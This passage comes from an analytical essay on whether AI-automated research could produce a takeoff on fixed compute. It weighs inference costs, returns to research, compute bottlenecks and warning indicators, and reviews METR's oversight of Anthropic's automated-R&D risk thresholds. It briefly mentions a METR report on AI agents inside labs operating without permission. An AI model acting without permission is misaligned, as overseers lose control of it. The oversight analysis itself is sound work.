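Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the yearly fall in price at 5- to 10-fold, and cites separate work that found a 24.5-fold fall on one mathematics test and a 3.2-fold fall on another. An older Epoch AI study, *LLM inference price trends*, gives a range from 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the score chosen.

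The statistical method also matters. The forum post *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every …* fits three kinds of line to results from one coding test. By one method, costs halve every 2.4 months, a yearly fall of about 30-fold. By another, they halve every month, a yearly fall of about 3,000-fold. Thirteenfold is the best recent estimate, but any single figure depends heavily on the test and the method.

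### Prices and the compute behind them

All of these figures are prices that customers pay. A takeoff on a fixed number of chips depends on how much compute the work needs, and prices can fall even if that amount stays the same.

AI has become cheaper partly because chips have improved. Roodman and Bye report that AI has been getting cheaper six times as fast as compute. If they are comparing rates on a logarithmic scale, the price of compute has fallen about 1.5-fold a year. Dividing the 13-fold annual fall in AI prices by 1.5 leaves a fall of about 8.5-fold from everything else, mainly better models and software and lower profit margins. Of these, a company that had stopped buying chips could count only on better models and software.

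New chips are also becoming better suited to running agents. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. This makes a large AI workforce easier to run today, but the gain would also end if chips stopped improving.

Subsidies are another possible reason. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that AI companies lose money and that investors are covering part of the true cost. A constant subsidy would lower every price without changing the trend, so only a growing subsidy would exaggerate the fall. But prices that drop 13-fold a year are 169 times lower after two years, and subsidies are unlikely to explain much of a change that large.

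OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) provides direct evidence that software is reducing the compute needed for inference, and that AI is doing some of the work. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, rewrote the low-level programs that carry out its calculations on the chips, which together with related improvements reduced the cost of serving users by 20%. Sol also designed and ran hundreds of experiments to improve a small helper model, which guesses the next few tokens so that the main model can check them all at once. The improved helper made text generation more than 15% more efficient.

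If the two gains are separate, the same chips can now do about 1.4 times as much work. This is an example of AI improving the efficiency of AI, the second feedback loop described earlier. The gain is small compared with the 8.5-fold annual fall, and gains of this kind are limited. Cunningham and colleagues note that if such a program already uses half of what a chip can do, it can become at most twice as fast. OpenAI's agents still failed most complex coding tasks related to inference in November 2026, so people are probably still responsible for much of the progress.

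### What the best models cost

The cost of running frontier models has no single trend because the leading models differ so much. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol came within one point of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a broad index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, at roughly half the cost per task. On a test of long professional tasks, Sol scored 11 points higher than Fable 5 at about a quarter of the cost.

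These comparisons are rough and come from OpenAI, which sells the cheaper model. OpenAI first reported that Sol cost about a third less than Fable 5 on one coding index, and later that month reported that Sol cost less than half as much.

Customers also choose how much to spend on each task, but near the top of a model's ability, extra spending can bring little extra performance. At its highest setting, GPT-5.6 runs four agents in parallel, which finishes work sooner but uses more tokens. On tests of web research, command-line work and computer security, Sol scored only two or three points higher with four agents than with one.

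Total bills have risen because people use AI for more and longer work. *AI keeps getting cheaper, your bill keeps going up* (2026), from the business school IMD, gives an example in which the price of a unit of AI work falls from $1 to $0.10, but a job that took one unit now takes 50, so the cost of the job rises from $1 to $5. Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months after an AI coding tool spread among its 5,000 engineers.

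Agents still look inexpensive relative to people for work that agents can do. At OpenAI, each researcher's agents work a combined 25 hours or so a day and cost $940 or more at list prices, which is at least $38 an hour. The Claude agents in Anthropic's week-long research project cost about $22 an hour. A researcher who costs a company $500,000 a year and works 2,000 hours costs $250 an hour. An agent's hour can be worth much less than a person's, but the difference in cost leaves a wide margin before the agent becomes the more expensive option.

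That margin shrinks when people have to correct the work. Another reader of Roodman and Bye's article argued that the real cost of a finished job includes failed attempts, the software around the model and the person who approves the result, and that this total is falling much more slowly. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. When no model does a task well enough, the relative cost includes the time a person needs to finish it.

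### Ord and Greenblatt on where the gains came from

The possibility that counts most against a takeoff is that models have improved mainly because people spend more on each answer. Ord argues in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that this explains most of the recent progress. The rapid growth of pretraining had driven earlier progress, but it stalled, and companies turned to reasoning models.

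In Ord's view, reinforcement learning helps these models mostly by teaching them to make good use of longer written reasoning. A company can spread the one-time cost of training over all its users, but it pays for the extra inference with every answer.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) sets out Ord's main calculation, which uses two charts of mathematics competition scores that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Using 100 times as much inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain. Ord concludes that matching the gain from 100 times as much inference compute would take 100 × 100, or 10,000, times as much reinforcement learning compute.

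Ord also found that agents can do longer and longer tasks, but the dollar cost of those tasks may be growing faster than their length, according to *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*. For some models, he found that an hour's worth of work cost almost as much as hiring a person to do it.

If Ord is right, a takeoff with a fixed supply of chips would be much harder. A company can make its AI researchers better by letting each one think ten times as long, but then it can run only a tenth as many. Another tenfold increase would leave it with a hundredth of the original number. Longer thinking can also make each round of research take more time.

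Ryan Greenblatt's reply, Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, argues that spending per task rises for two reasons, only one of which is a problem. In the example at the start of this section, the best model went from a one-hour job for $5 to a ten-hour job for $50. Its cost per task rose tenfold only because the job was ten times as long, and it stayed at 5% of what a person would charge. Models could keep improving this way without ever becoming more expensive than people.

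If the ten-hour job had cost $500, the model would have gone from 5% of a person's cost to 50%. Another such improvement would make it five times as expensive as a person. Greenblatt uses the term "inference scaling" only for gains that raise the model's cost relative to a person's, because a company can't repeat them for long.

He expects a model's cost to grow in proportion to task length until the task nears the limit of the model's ability. Beyond that point, extra compute helps much less. For example, doubling the length of a task whose answer is easy to check might take eight times the compute. A more capable model can handle longer tasks before reaching that point.

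Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 was of the repeatable kind, with exceptions such as AI's gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. His charts used invented data, so they clarify the question but can't settle it. A reader suggested testing it directly by checking whether the cost of inference doubles faster than the length of the tasks.

Epoch AI gives Ord a different reply, arguing that even if a new ability is expensive at first, it soon gets cheaper. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to do the same. Its tokens cost more, but the total cost still fell about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

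Epoch AI also doubts the 10,000-fold figure because it relies on a few points read from charts with no numbers on the horizontal axis. Better training methods can change the result too. In one study, an improved reinforcement learning method gained more than twice as much from each increase in compute as an older one, though the study used far less compute than o1 did.

Later results mostly support Greenblatt. On ExploitBench, a computer security test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.5%, compared with 47.9% for GPT-5.5, while using a similar number of tokens. OpenAI appears to charge the same price per token for both, so the gain did not come from spending more. On OSWorld, a test of computer use, Sol did better than Claude Opus 4.8 with 85% fewer tokens.

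Some gains still come partly from using more inference. On ExploitGym, where agents try to turn known weaknesses into working attacks, the success rate rose from 15.1% with GPT-5.5 to 24.9% with Sol when both had two hours. Giving Sol six hours raised it to 33.7%. The better model and the extra time each contributed about half of the total increase.

Ord's account also implied a slowdown. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* points out that if inference had been the main cause of progress since 2024, the length of tasks that models can complete should soon go back to doubling about every seven months, as it did before 2024, rather than every three and a half months, as it did in 2024 and 2025. The post predicted that this slowdown would begin in 2026. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had before October 2025. But METR used a different measure that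 doesn't hold spending per task constant, so its finding is stronger evidence against an imminent slowdown than against Ord's explanation of earlier gains.

### Whether expensive models would prevent a takeoff

Even if the best models did become much more expensive to run, AI research could still speed up in two ways.

One is for companies to spend more. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A participant in *The Scaling Sequence Discussion Thread with Toby Ord* raised OpenAI's argument that although costs may be growing exponentially, the value of the results is too, and the revenue pays for the next round. This is the economic route described earlier, which doesn't count as a takeoff because it depends on buying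 more and more chips.

The other way is to use older abilities once they have become cheap, which works even without new chips. Suppose a model can do useful research but costs ten times too much for a company to run many copies. If its cost falls 13-fold a year, the company has to wait about 11 months, or a little over six months at the faster rate that Roodman and Bye find for new abilities. Without new chips, the waits would be somewhat longer.

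OpenAI's own tests show how quickly the price of AI research ability can fall. The company combines several tests of AI research tasks, such as finding bugs in research code and improving another model, into a single score. The GPT-5.5 price is inferred from OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.6 Terra costs half as much.

| Model | Price per million tokens of output | Combined score on AI research tasks | Score on writing fast programs for chips |
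|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $30 | 57.9% | 61.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $15 | 56.3% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $6 | 41.9% | 22.4% |
| GPT-5.5 (the previous generation) | About $30 | 41.7% | 29.3% |

Luna matches GPT-5.5's combined score at a fifth of the price per token, and Terra does almost as well as Sol at half the price. But Luna did worse than GPT-5.5 on three of the four tests that OpenAI lists separately, including the one on programs for chips. Epoch AI has found more generally that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be brittle, and that benchmarks can overstate their abilities. It also suspects that models below some minimum size can't be good general agents, however good their training.

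OpenAI's researchers don't seem to find older abilities good enough either. Their spending on AI jumped last summer, probably because they had moved to a more expensive model, and they would have had little reason to pay more if a cheaper one had served them as well. But they had no need to economise if the better model was worth its cost, and the formula for effective researchers suggests that it often is.

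The formula assumes that enough copies of a weaker model can always replace a stronger one. If each new advance instead needed ideas that only the latest model could have, older abilities would not be enough, and a takeoff on fixed chips would require the latest model's usefulness to rise faster than the compute it needs. At the lowest estimate of γ, the compute per copy could grow almost tenfold for every 15 ECI points before the number of effective researchers fell. The comparisons between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 show no sign of compute growing that fast.

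A more realistic danger is having to wait for each new ability to become cheap enough to use widely. These waits would limit the pace of progress in the same way as waiting for new human data, unless they kept getting shorter. That could happen if AI took over more of the work of making models cheaper, as GPT-5.6 Sol has begun to do.

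## How all three signs could appear without a takeoff

Suppose AI does nearly all the thinking in a company's research, training needs little new human data, and each chip supports more useful research every month. The company's progress could still slow down. It could run short of compute for experiments, or its AI workforce could grow too slowly to make up for good ideas getting harder to find. AI might improve only some of the steps in building a model, or the models might improve quickly only at work that a computer can check.

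### More researchers than experiments

Automation could increase research labour far faster than a company can add chips. The leading companies employ only thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run enough AI models to match about 20 million researchers, if it used all its inference compute for research and expert-level models cost no more to run than today's.

The value of so much extra labour depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

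research effort = (a × compute^ρ + (1 − a) × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here a is the weight of compute, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. When σ is 1, the formula becomes a product of powers, like Redwood Research's.

The table shows how research effort changes if labour grows while compute for experiments stays fixed. The two inputs have equal weight, and research effort starts at 1.

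| Research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 5.3 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 8.3 | 32 | 266 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 16 | No limit | No limit |

When σ is 0.5, the formula becomes 1/(0.5/compute + 0.5/labour). If compute stays at 1 while labour grows, the second term approaches zero but the first remains 0.5, so research effort can at most double. At 0.8, the inputs are still complements, but research effort can grow up to 16-fold, so there could be a very large speed-up before progress fades.

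Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that if σ is below 1 and the number of chips is fixed, an intelligence explosion requires each improvement to make the next so much easier that a fixed team of people could have set one off without AI. They find such a large effect fairly implausible.

To estimate σ, they examined how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and research compute from 2014 to 2024, as compute became much cheaper relative to wages. If staff and compute were complements, the share spent on staff should have grown, because cheap chips would have made people the scarce input. The share fell instead, which suggests that the inputs are substitutes. In this version of the model, the estimate of σ is 2.58.

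The other version counts experiments instead of chips. As the best models grow, experiments close to their size need more compute, and the cost of each experiment rose faster than wages. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, just as a car maker has to spend more on bolts when their price rises. This version estimates σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

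Each estimate stays on its own side of 1 even after Whitfill and Wu allow for errors in their data, so the conflict comes mainly from the choice of model. They point out that accounting for the size of frontier models should not have changed the result if the first version were right. This favours the second version, although its data are worse.

They had no direct figures for experiment compute, so they assumed it was one-third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This means the number of full-sized experiments a company could run never changes in their data, which they acknowledge could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate for OpenAI in the same year, in which experiment compute was nine times the compute for final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would affect the result only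 if the true ratio changed over the years, because a constant error would cancel out.

The sample also has only 27 yearly observations, and some of the wages come from job advertisements. Companies were adding chips much faster than people during those years. Automation would add research labor faster than chips, so neither estimate is a reliable guide to it.

### Whether small experiments are enough

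The disagreement is largely about how big an experiment has to be. Forethought argues that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a company could run more experiments on the same chips. If researchers could train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could run experiments at that scale. Whitfill and Wu reply that the same algorithms also make the company's best model more advanced. If researchers have to test ideas on models close to that size, they can run no more tests than before.

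Smaller experiments may be good enough. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. A company with enough experiment compute for nine full-sized training runs could instead run 9,000 experiments at a thousandth of the size. But if researchers always need experiments of that size, the number they can run rises only once. For an acceleration to continue this way, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large training runs from small experiments.

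AI could also choose experiments better and learn more from each one. Forethought suggests AI could find bugs before a run starts, stop a run as soon as the answer is clear, and compare the results with those of every earlier experiment. It could also put more effort into work that needs little compute, such as the software that lets a model use tools. These workarounds could take time, so progress might be slower than with more chips.

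Experiments and training also take time, no matter how many researchers there are. The longest training runs can take three months or more. Forethought suggests using part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. After a 30-fold gain, for example, a developer could make the next run a third as long and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a better model. Rounds of progress could then keep getting shorter, but each would improve the model less than if the whole gain had gone into improving it.

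The most useful extra indicator here is how large an experiment must be, as a fraction of a full training run, before a company trusts its result. An acceleration is more likely to last if that fraction keeps falling. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute, which would measure σ directly. This would be expensive with human researchers, but a company could vary AI labour more cheaply.

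### When each discovery takes more work

Even with plenty of experiments, an AI workforce has to grow quickly enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. Forethought's Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson measure this with r, the number of times software doubles when the total research on it doubles. When growth is steady, r equals the return to research defined earlier.

They explain it with an imaginary company whose one AI researcher writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of the company's software, so it can then run two AI researchers on the same chips. The outcome depends on how many papers the next doubling takes.

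| | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers at work | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Papers needed, if each doubling takes three times as many | 2 | 6 | 18 |
| Time needed | 2 months | 3 months | 4.5 months |
| Papers needed, if each doubling takes 1.5 times as many | 2 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Time needed | 2 months | 1.5 months | 1.1 months |

AI does all the research in both cases, and the same chips do twice as much work after each doubling. Yet progress slows in the first case, where r is about 0.6, and speeds up in the second, where r is about 1.7. If AI researchers never duplicate one another's work, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

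Tadepalli collects estimates of r from several fields. The last column applies the formula to each central estimate.

| What improved | Central estimate of r | Range | Each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 28% shorter |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 13% shorter |
| AI efficiency, mainly in running models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 4% shorter |
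| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 15% longer |

Forethought thinks the true value for AI could be higher than such figures, because most of them measure only training efficiency and leave out later improvements and new abilities. Its best guess was about 1 to 4. It then lowered this to about 0.5 to 2, because researchers made all the measured progress while their supply of chips was growing, and they would make less with a fixed supply.

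Whitfill and Wu's conditions lead to a similar adjustment. If labour and experiment compute combine as in Redwood Research's formula, with an exponent of 0.55 on labour, r must exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8, for progress to accelerate with a fixed supply of chips. Of the central estimates in the table, only the one for language models exceeds this threshold, and only slightly.

### Doubts about the estimates

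The estimates also rest on rough measures of research effort. According to Chan and colleagues, one set of estimates measures effort by the number of people who published papers in a field. This misses people in neighbouring fields whose ideas are used in the field, and if their numbers grew at a different rate, the estimate of r will be wrong.

Some past discoveries may have been possible only because companies kept building larger models. Forethought compares this to picking the low-hanging fruit at each new scale, which would stop if the number of chips stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example:

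capability = the smaller of efficiency and training compute × training compute

Suppose training compute is fixed at 10. As efficiency rises from 1 to 10, capability rises from 10 to 100. Further efficiency gains then add nothing until the company gets more chips. The economists add that researchers may have developed methods that suit large models because they expected to have more chips. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers might look for and find different methods.

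Economists have tested the models behind r mostly against growth of a few percent a year, so the models may not apply to a workforce that grows a hundredfold within months. On the other hand, the models count a better researcher as a larger number of ordinary ones, which may undervalue gains in AI's ability.

Even if r is above 1, it also can't stay there, because it has to fall as software approaches the physical limits of the chips. An acceleration could begin and later fade. Forethought sees no reason to expect the limits to lie just above human ability. It says developers will probably train the first AI able to do all AI research with far more computation than a human brain uses from birth to adulthood, so there should be plenty of room for improvement.

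Progress can be very fast even while it is slowing. Suppose r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. Each later doubling takes longer than the last, with the next four taking 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, but software still improves about 30-fold in ten months. All three signs could be present throughout, and the year would look dramatic to outsiders.

The change in length from one doubling to the next is therefore a better indicator than the speed of any single doubling. To track it, companies would need to report how fast their algorithms' efficiency and their research effort are growing. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the growth of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether a takeoff happens, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%. A takeoff happened in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth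 and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

### Growth spurts

AI is likely to help with some parts of model development much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues show how this could produce a temporary "growth spurt".

Suppose building a model costs $100 million, half for pretraining and half for running the model through practice tasks in reinforcement learning. If AI makes the practice 100 times cheaper but doesn't change the cost of pretraining, the total falls to $50.5 million. The hundredfold gain in one process makes the whole only 1.98 times as efficient.

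The arithmetic is the same as in Amdahl's law, so the gain would be larger if practice had made up more of the cost.

The feedback loop weakens at the same time. At first, making practice 1% cheaper lowers the total cost by 0.5%. After the hundredfold gain, practice accounts for only 1% of the cost, so another 1% saving lowers the total by 0.01%, which makes that link in the loop one-fiftieth as strong. A loop that started with a strength of 1.5 would fall to the threshold of 1 once practice became twice as efficient, which would raise overall efficiency by only a third.

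Spurts are most likely where AI can check its own work using little compute. The economists expect AI to help more with making inference faster than with designing new kinds of network, because a speed test takes little compute, while testing a new design may need a large training run. Cunningham and Manish Shetty have compared AI research to picking apples, where AI can reach only up to a certain height. A new model reaches higher branches and quickly strips them. Progress then slows until a better model arrives or people pick the higher apples.

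Inventing new approaches might be the part of research that AI can't speed up. The essay *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that current systems are especially good at exploiting existing paradigms, particularly where feedback is plentiful, but may be worse at creating new ones. Rapid progress within the present approach would then run into diminishing returns. However, the essay predicts that AI will help find new approaches over the coming decade, at first by working alongside human researchers.

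Progress may keep accelerating after a growth spurt. When one process becomes cheap, the other accounts for almost all of the cost, so a company has a strong incentive to assign its AI researchers to it. Progress could then continue as a series of spurts, if AI can improve each new bottleneck in turn. To tell whether this is happening, outsiders would need efficiency figures for each stage of development and AI's contribution to each, because overall efficiency could double through gains in a single process that has little room left to improve.

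### Lambert's lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert of Interconnects expects many small losses instead of one decisive bottleneck. He calls this "lossy self-improvement" and thinks progress will look closer to linear than exponential.

His first reason is that AI is best at improving one score at a time, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. He thinks over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in gaining the last 1–3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at something else. When he was a doctoral student, from 2017 to 2022, many people were excited about programs that automatically searched for better network designs, but these programs never changed his job. He expects language models to do more than those programs did, but not enough to replace top researchers soon.

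Lambert also expects each additional agent to add less. A researcher gains a lot from directing three or four agents, and some people can make use of 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Having AI manage the agents might not solve this, because copies of similar models tend to propose similar solutions. People will also still decide which projects get billions of dollars' worth of chips, though he considers this a smaller source of friction.

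These reasons rest on an idea that Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, called the "complexity brake". The more scientists learn about intelligence, the harder it becomes to learn more. This is a broader version of the claim that ideas get harder to find, so r should already capture much of its effect, at least while the difficulty keeps growing at the same rate.

Small losses in a feedback loop can matter a great deal because they multiply. Suppose a gain passes through five steps before it speeds up the next round of research, and friction removes a tenth of it at each step. Only 0.9^5, or 59%, gets through. A loop with a strength of 1.5 without friction would then have a strength of 0.89, and the acceleration would fade.

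But friction can shrink. AI can take over some of the coordination that now limits researchers, and a company that loses time to a slow step has a strong incentive to redesign its work. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* grants that AI might get around human bottlenecks this way, as Indian drug makers did when they invented much cheaper manufacturing processes in the 1990s. It adds that their success took years of trial and institutional change.

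METR found no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic for the coming year, which is the best recent evidence against strong friction. Mowshowitz reports that METR also saw no strongly diminishing returns. These findings make a sudden stop in 2027 less likely.

The finding is much weaker evidence about a takeoff, because Anthropic's supply of chips is growing rapidly and a shortage of experiment compute might appear only if that growth stopped. If Tadepalli is right that Anthropic gave its researchers more compute as AI made them more productive, the company may have avoided a bottleneck by buying more compute.

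Lambert's argument is a reason to measure what additional agents achieve. A company could give the same research problem to 10, 100 and 1,000 agents and compare the results. If most of the benefit came from the first ten, a rapidly growing AI workforce would be a misleading sign of a takeoff.

### Acceleration only in what computers can check

Even a lasting acceleration might not extend to everything people want from AI. The feedback loop requires only the abilities that improve algorithms, which Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capabilities. Broad capabilities, which matter for the rest of the economy, could improve much more slowly.

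If successive tenfold gains in efficiency take 12, 6 and 3 months, research is clearly accelerating. But if those gains raise broad capability by 10, 5 and 2.5 points, capability still improves by 10 points a year throughout. Someone who followed only the company's research would see a takeoff, even though the usefulness of its AI in other work was improving steadily.

The economists think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They expect it to favour fields where a computer can check the result, such as software, games and mathematics. A narrow acceleration could still have serious consequences. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI could become superhuman in mathematics and computer security long before it did so in general, though this would also give society more time to respond.

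Reed doubts that automated research would soon produce general superintelligence and expects a "Goodhart Singularity" instead. The name comes from Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. For example, AI researchers in a data centre could give each new model a test of political skill and train it until it scored very well. Without real elections, they couldn't tell whether the model had become a better politician or only better at the test.

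Reed finds support in how companies now train their models. Mechanize, which builds training environments, says one engineer spends about a week on each environment to fix one weakness in a leading model. Reed reasons that companies would not need to fix weaknesses one at a time if skills spread easily from one field to another. He also points out that today's models have uneven abilities. For example, one could beat Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but still lose at noughts and crosses.

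This is evidence about current training methods, and automated researchers might find better ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe how a narrow acceleration could become a broad one. An AI trying only to raise its benchmark scores might discover a way to learn from very few examples and to keep learning while in use. Models could then learn unfamiliar work while doing it, and much of the gap between narrow and broad abilities could close quickly. This depends on whether automated researchers in a data centre could recognise such a method, which Reed and Davidson dispute.

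The indicator for this possibility is how much faster AI improves at work that a program can grade than at work that takes human judgement or a real outcome to grade. Some evidence already suggests a difference. METR's estimate of a doubled pace covers only well-specified tasks, and in November 2026 the leading models did not meet the standard Epoch AI sets for employees when tested on its own work. But a single test can't show whether the models were catching up. Someone would have to repeat it with each new generation of models, using new tasks that companies had not trained them on.

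## How much warning the indicators give and who can see them

Anthropic's models began improving faster in about October 2025. Anthropic published its first estimates of a steeper trend in April 2026, and METR published its independent estimate on 5 November, roughly 13 months after the change. Such a slow warning helps only if a takeoff is more than a year away. The AI Futures Project now expects AI that can replace a company's researchers to arrive in 2027.

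### From a new model to a published result

A company's staff can use a new model months before customers can. They need time to turn its help into better methods, and those methods raise capability only after the company has trained a later model with them. Someone then has to test that model, compare it with enough earlier ones to see a change in the trend, and get permission to publish.

The comparison can be slow, especially if the acceleration is small. Suppose a company's models normally gain 15 index points a year, and any one score could be off by five points. If the pace doubles, the gap between the new trend and the old one grows by 1.25 points a month and exceeds the error after four months. If the pace rises only 1.3-fold, the gap takes more than 13 months to exceed the error.

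A fixed delay also matters more as progress speeds up. With a six-month delay, published evidence misses half a year of progress at the normal pace and two and a half years' worth at five times that pace. In a takeoff, it would fall further behind the models even if evaluators worked as quickly as before.

AI's share of the work changes earlier than the trend in capability. Claude went from writing almost none of Anthropic's code in early 2025 to writing most of it by the end of that year, while METR thinks AI became the main cause of faster progress only later. But Claude's share of the code is now close to its maximum, so it can't give much more warning. The share of research that Claude "leads", about a quarter in September 2026, still has room to rise. Mowshowitz reports an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and has almost fully automated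 it by the end of that year. If that is right, this indicator gives about a year's notice.

The cost indicator can change too fast for occasional reports to give enough warning. The share of OpenAI's research compute used to run AI for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months, so it could go from negligible to large between two yearly reports. Dependence on human data gives little separate warning, because the expert corrections that agents still need also count as part of the human share of the work.

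### Output and productivity as late signs

In its Takeoff Tracker, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab deliberately avoids early signs. The tracker's 12 indicators are mostly direct measures of the economy, such as growth in output and productivity, where a transformation should eventually appear. In June 2026, the lab rated seven of them as neutral evidence of explosive growth, three as mild evidence and two as strong evidence.

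To produce these ratings, the lab works out how each measure behaved up to 2019 and simulates the range of values that would be normal in later years. It then compares the latest year's average with that range. An average in the top 20% counts as mild evidence, and one in the top 5% as strong evidence.

The lab centres the range on each measure's trend level in 2010, so a measure can get a strong rating just by continuing an old rise. The two measures rated strong are the share of income that goes to owners of capital and the share of business assets made up of software and research. Both have continued an old rise, so they are poor evidence of anything recent.

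Growth in output, labour productivity and overall efficiency did not depart from past trends. Averaging these measures over a year makes them even slower to show a change. If growth jumped overnight from 2% to 6%, the yearly average would be only 4% six months later.

Real interest rates might rise earlier. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers would have to pay them more interest. The lab found rates high but within their normal range. But this sign depends on what savers and investors believe, and most of them can't see inside AI companies.

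### What METR saw and what it could publish

Outsiders can test released models, follow prices and estimate how many chips a company has. They can't see the scores of unreleased models, how a company divides its chips between experiments and AI researchers, or what it expects from its next model. Even tests of released models are becoming less informative because, according to Kinniment and colleagues, the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

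METR saw much more at Anthropic, including internal benchmark scores, figures on each stage of training and forecasts for a future model. In return, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It could also freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

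Anthropic said it was withholding confidential details that might speed up its competitors. The redactions covered METR's reasons for thinking that AI now causes most of the acceleration, its analysis of several bottlenecks, and the forecasts for future models. This is the information an outsider would most want when judging whether a takeoff is near.

METR had fewer such problems with its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might operate without permission. Apart from exceptions noted in the text, none of the companies withheld anything important to the report's conclusions. The pace of research is probably harder to discuss openly because evidence about what speeds it up is also useful to competitors.

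Companies can partly solve this by giving trusted outsiders access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's, and said that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the companies they evaluate. The public gets an independent judgement but can't check it, and the arrangement depends on the company's consent. Mowshowitz favours a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which wouldn't require that consent.

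### "Less than a factor of 2"

Public summaries can leave out a lot, as Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows. The public version put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which also draws on a private version, it is plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

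Brinsa compares the two versions. Anthropic's private central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

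The public wording was accurate, but the threshold is 2, and data this rough can't distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR concluded that the public version understated the acceleration. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from the July models was low, and most of the researchers involved at both organisations lean towards thinking that those models had not crossed the threshold. But the public didn't learn how close the estimate was until November, 16 weeks after the date the estimate described.

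### Anthropic's threshold

The threshold comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, it is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of progress doubles, so that models improve as much in one year as they would have in two.

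The second route has several conditions:

- The pace must be double what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and also double the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help.
- It must be plausible that AI's automation of research accounts for a substantial part of the increase.
- It must seem likely that the acceleration would grow if the trend continued.

The result can depend on the choice of baseline. Suppose Anthropic's models gained an average of 15 points a year before AI helped much, but 20 a year during their best long stretch. If the best stretch is the baseline, the company would have to reach 40 points a year to double it, rather than the 30 needed to double the average.

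This route matters because progress could speed up a great deal while people still do some of the research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticises the argument in Anthropic's February risk report for missing that possibility. Anthropic clarified its definition of the threshold in April, after readers found the wording about doubling unclear.

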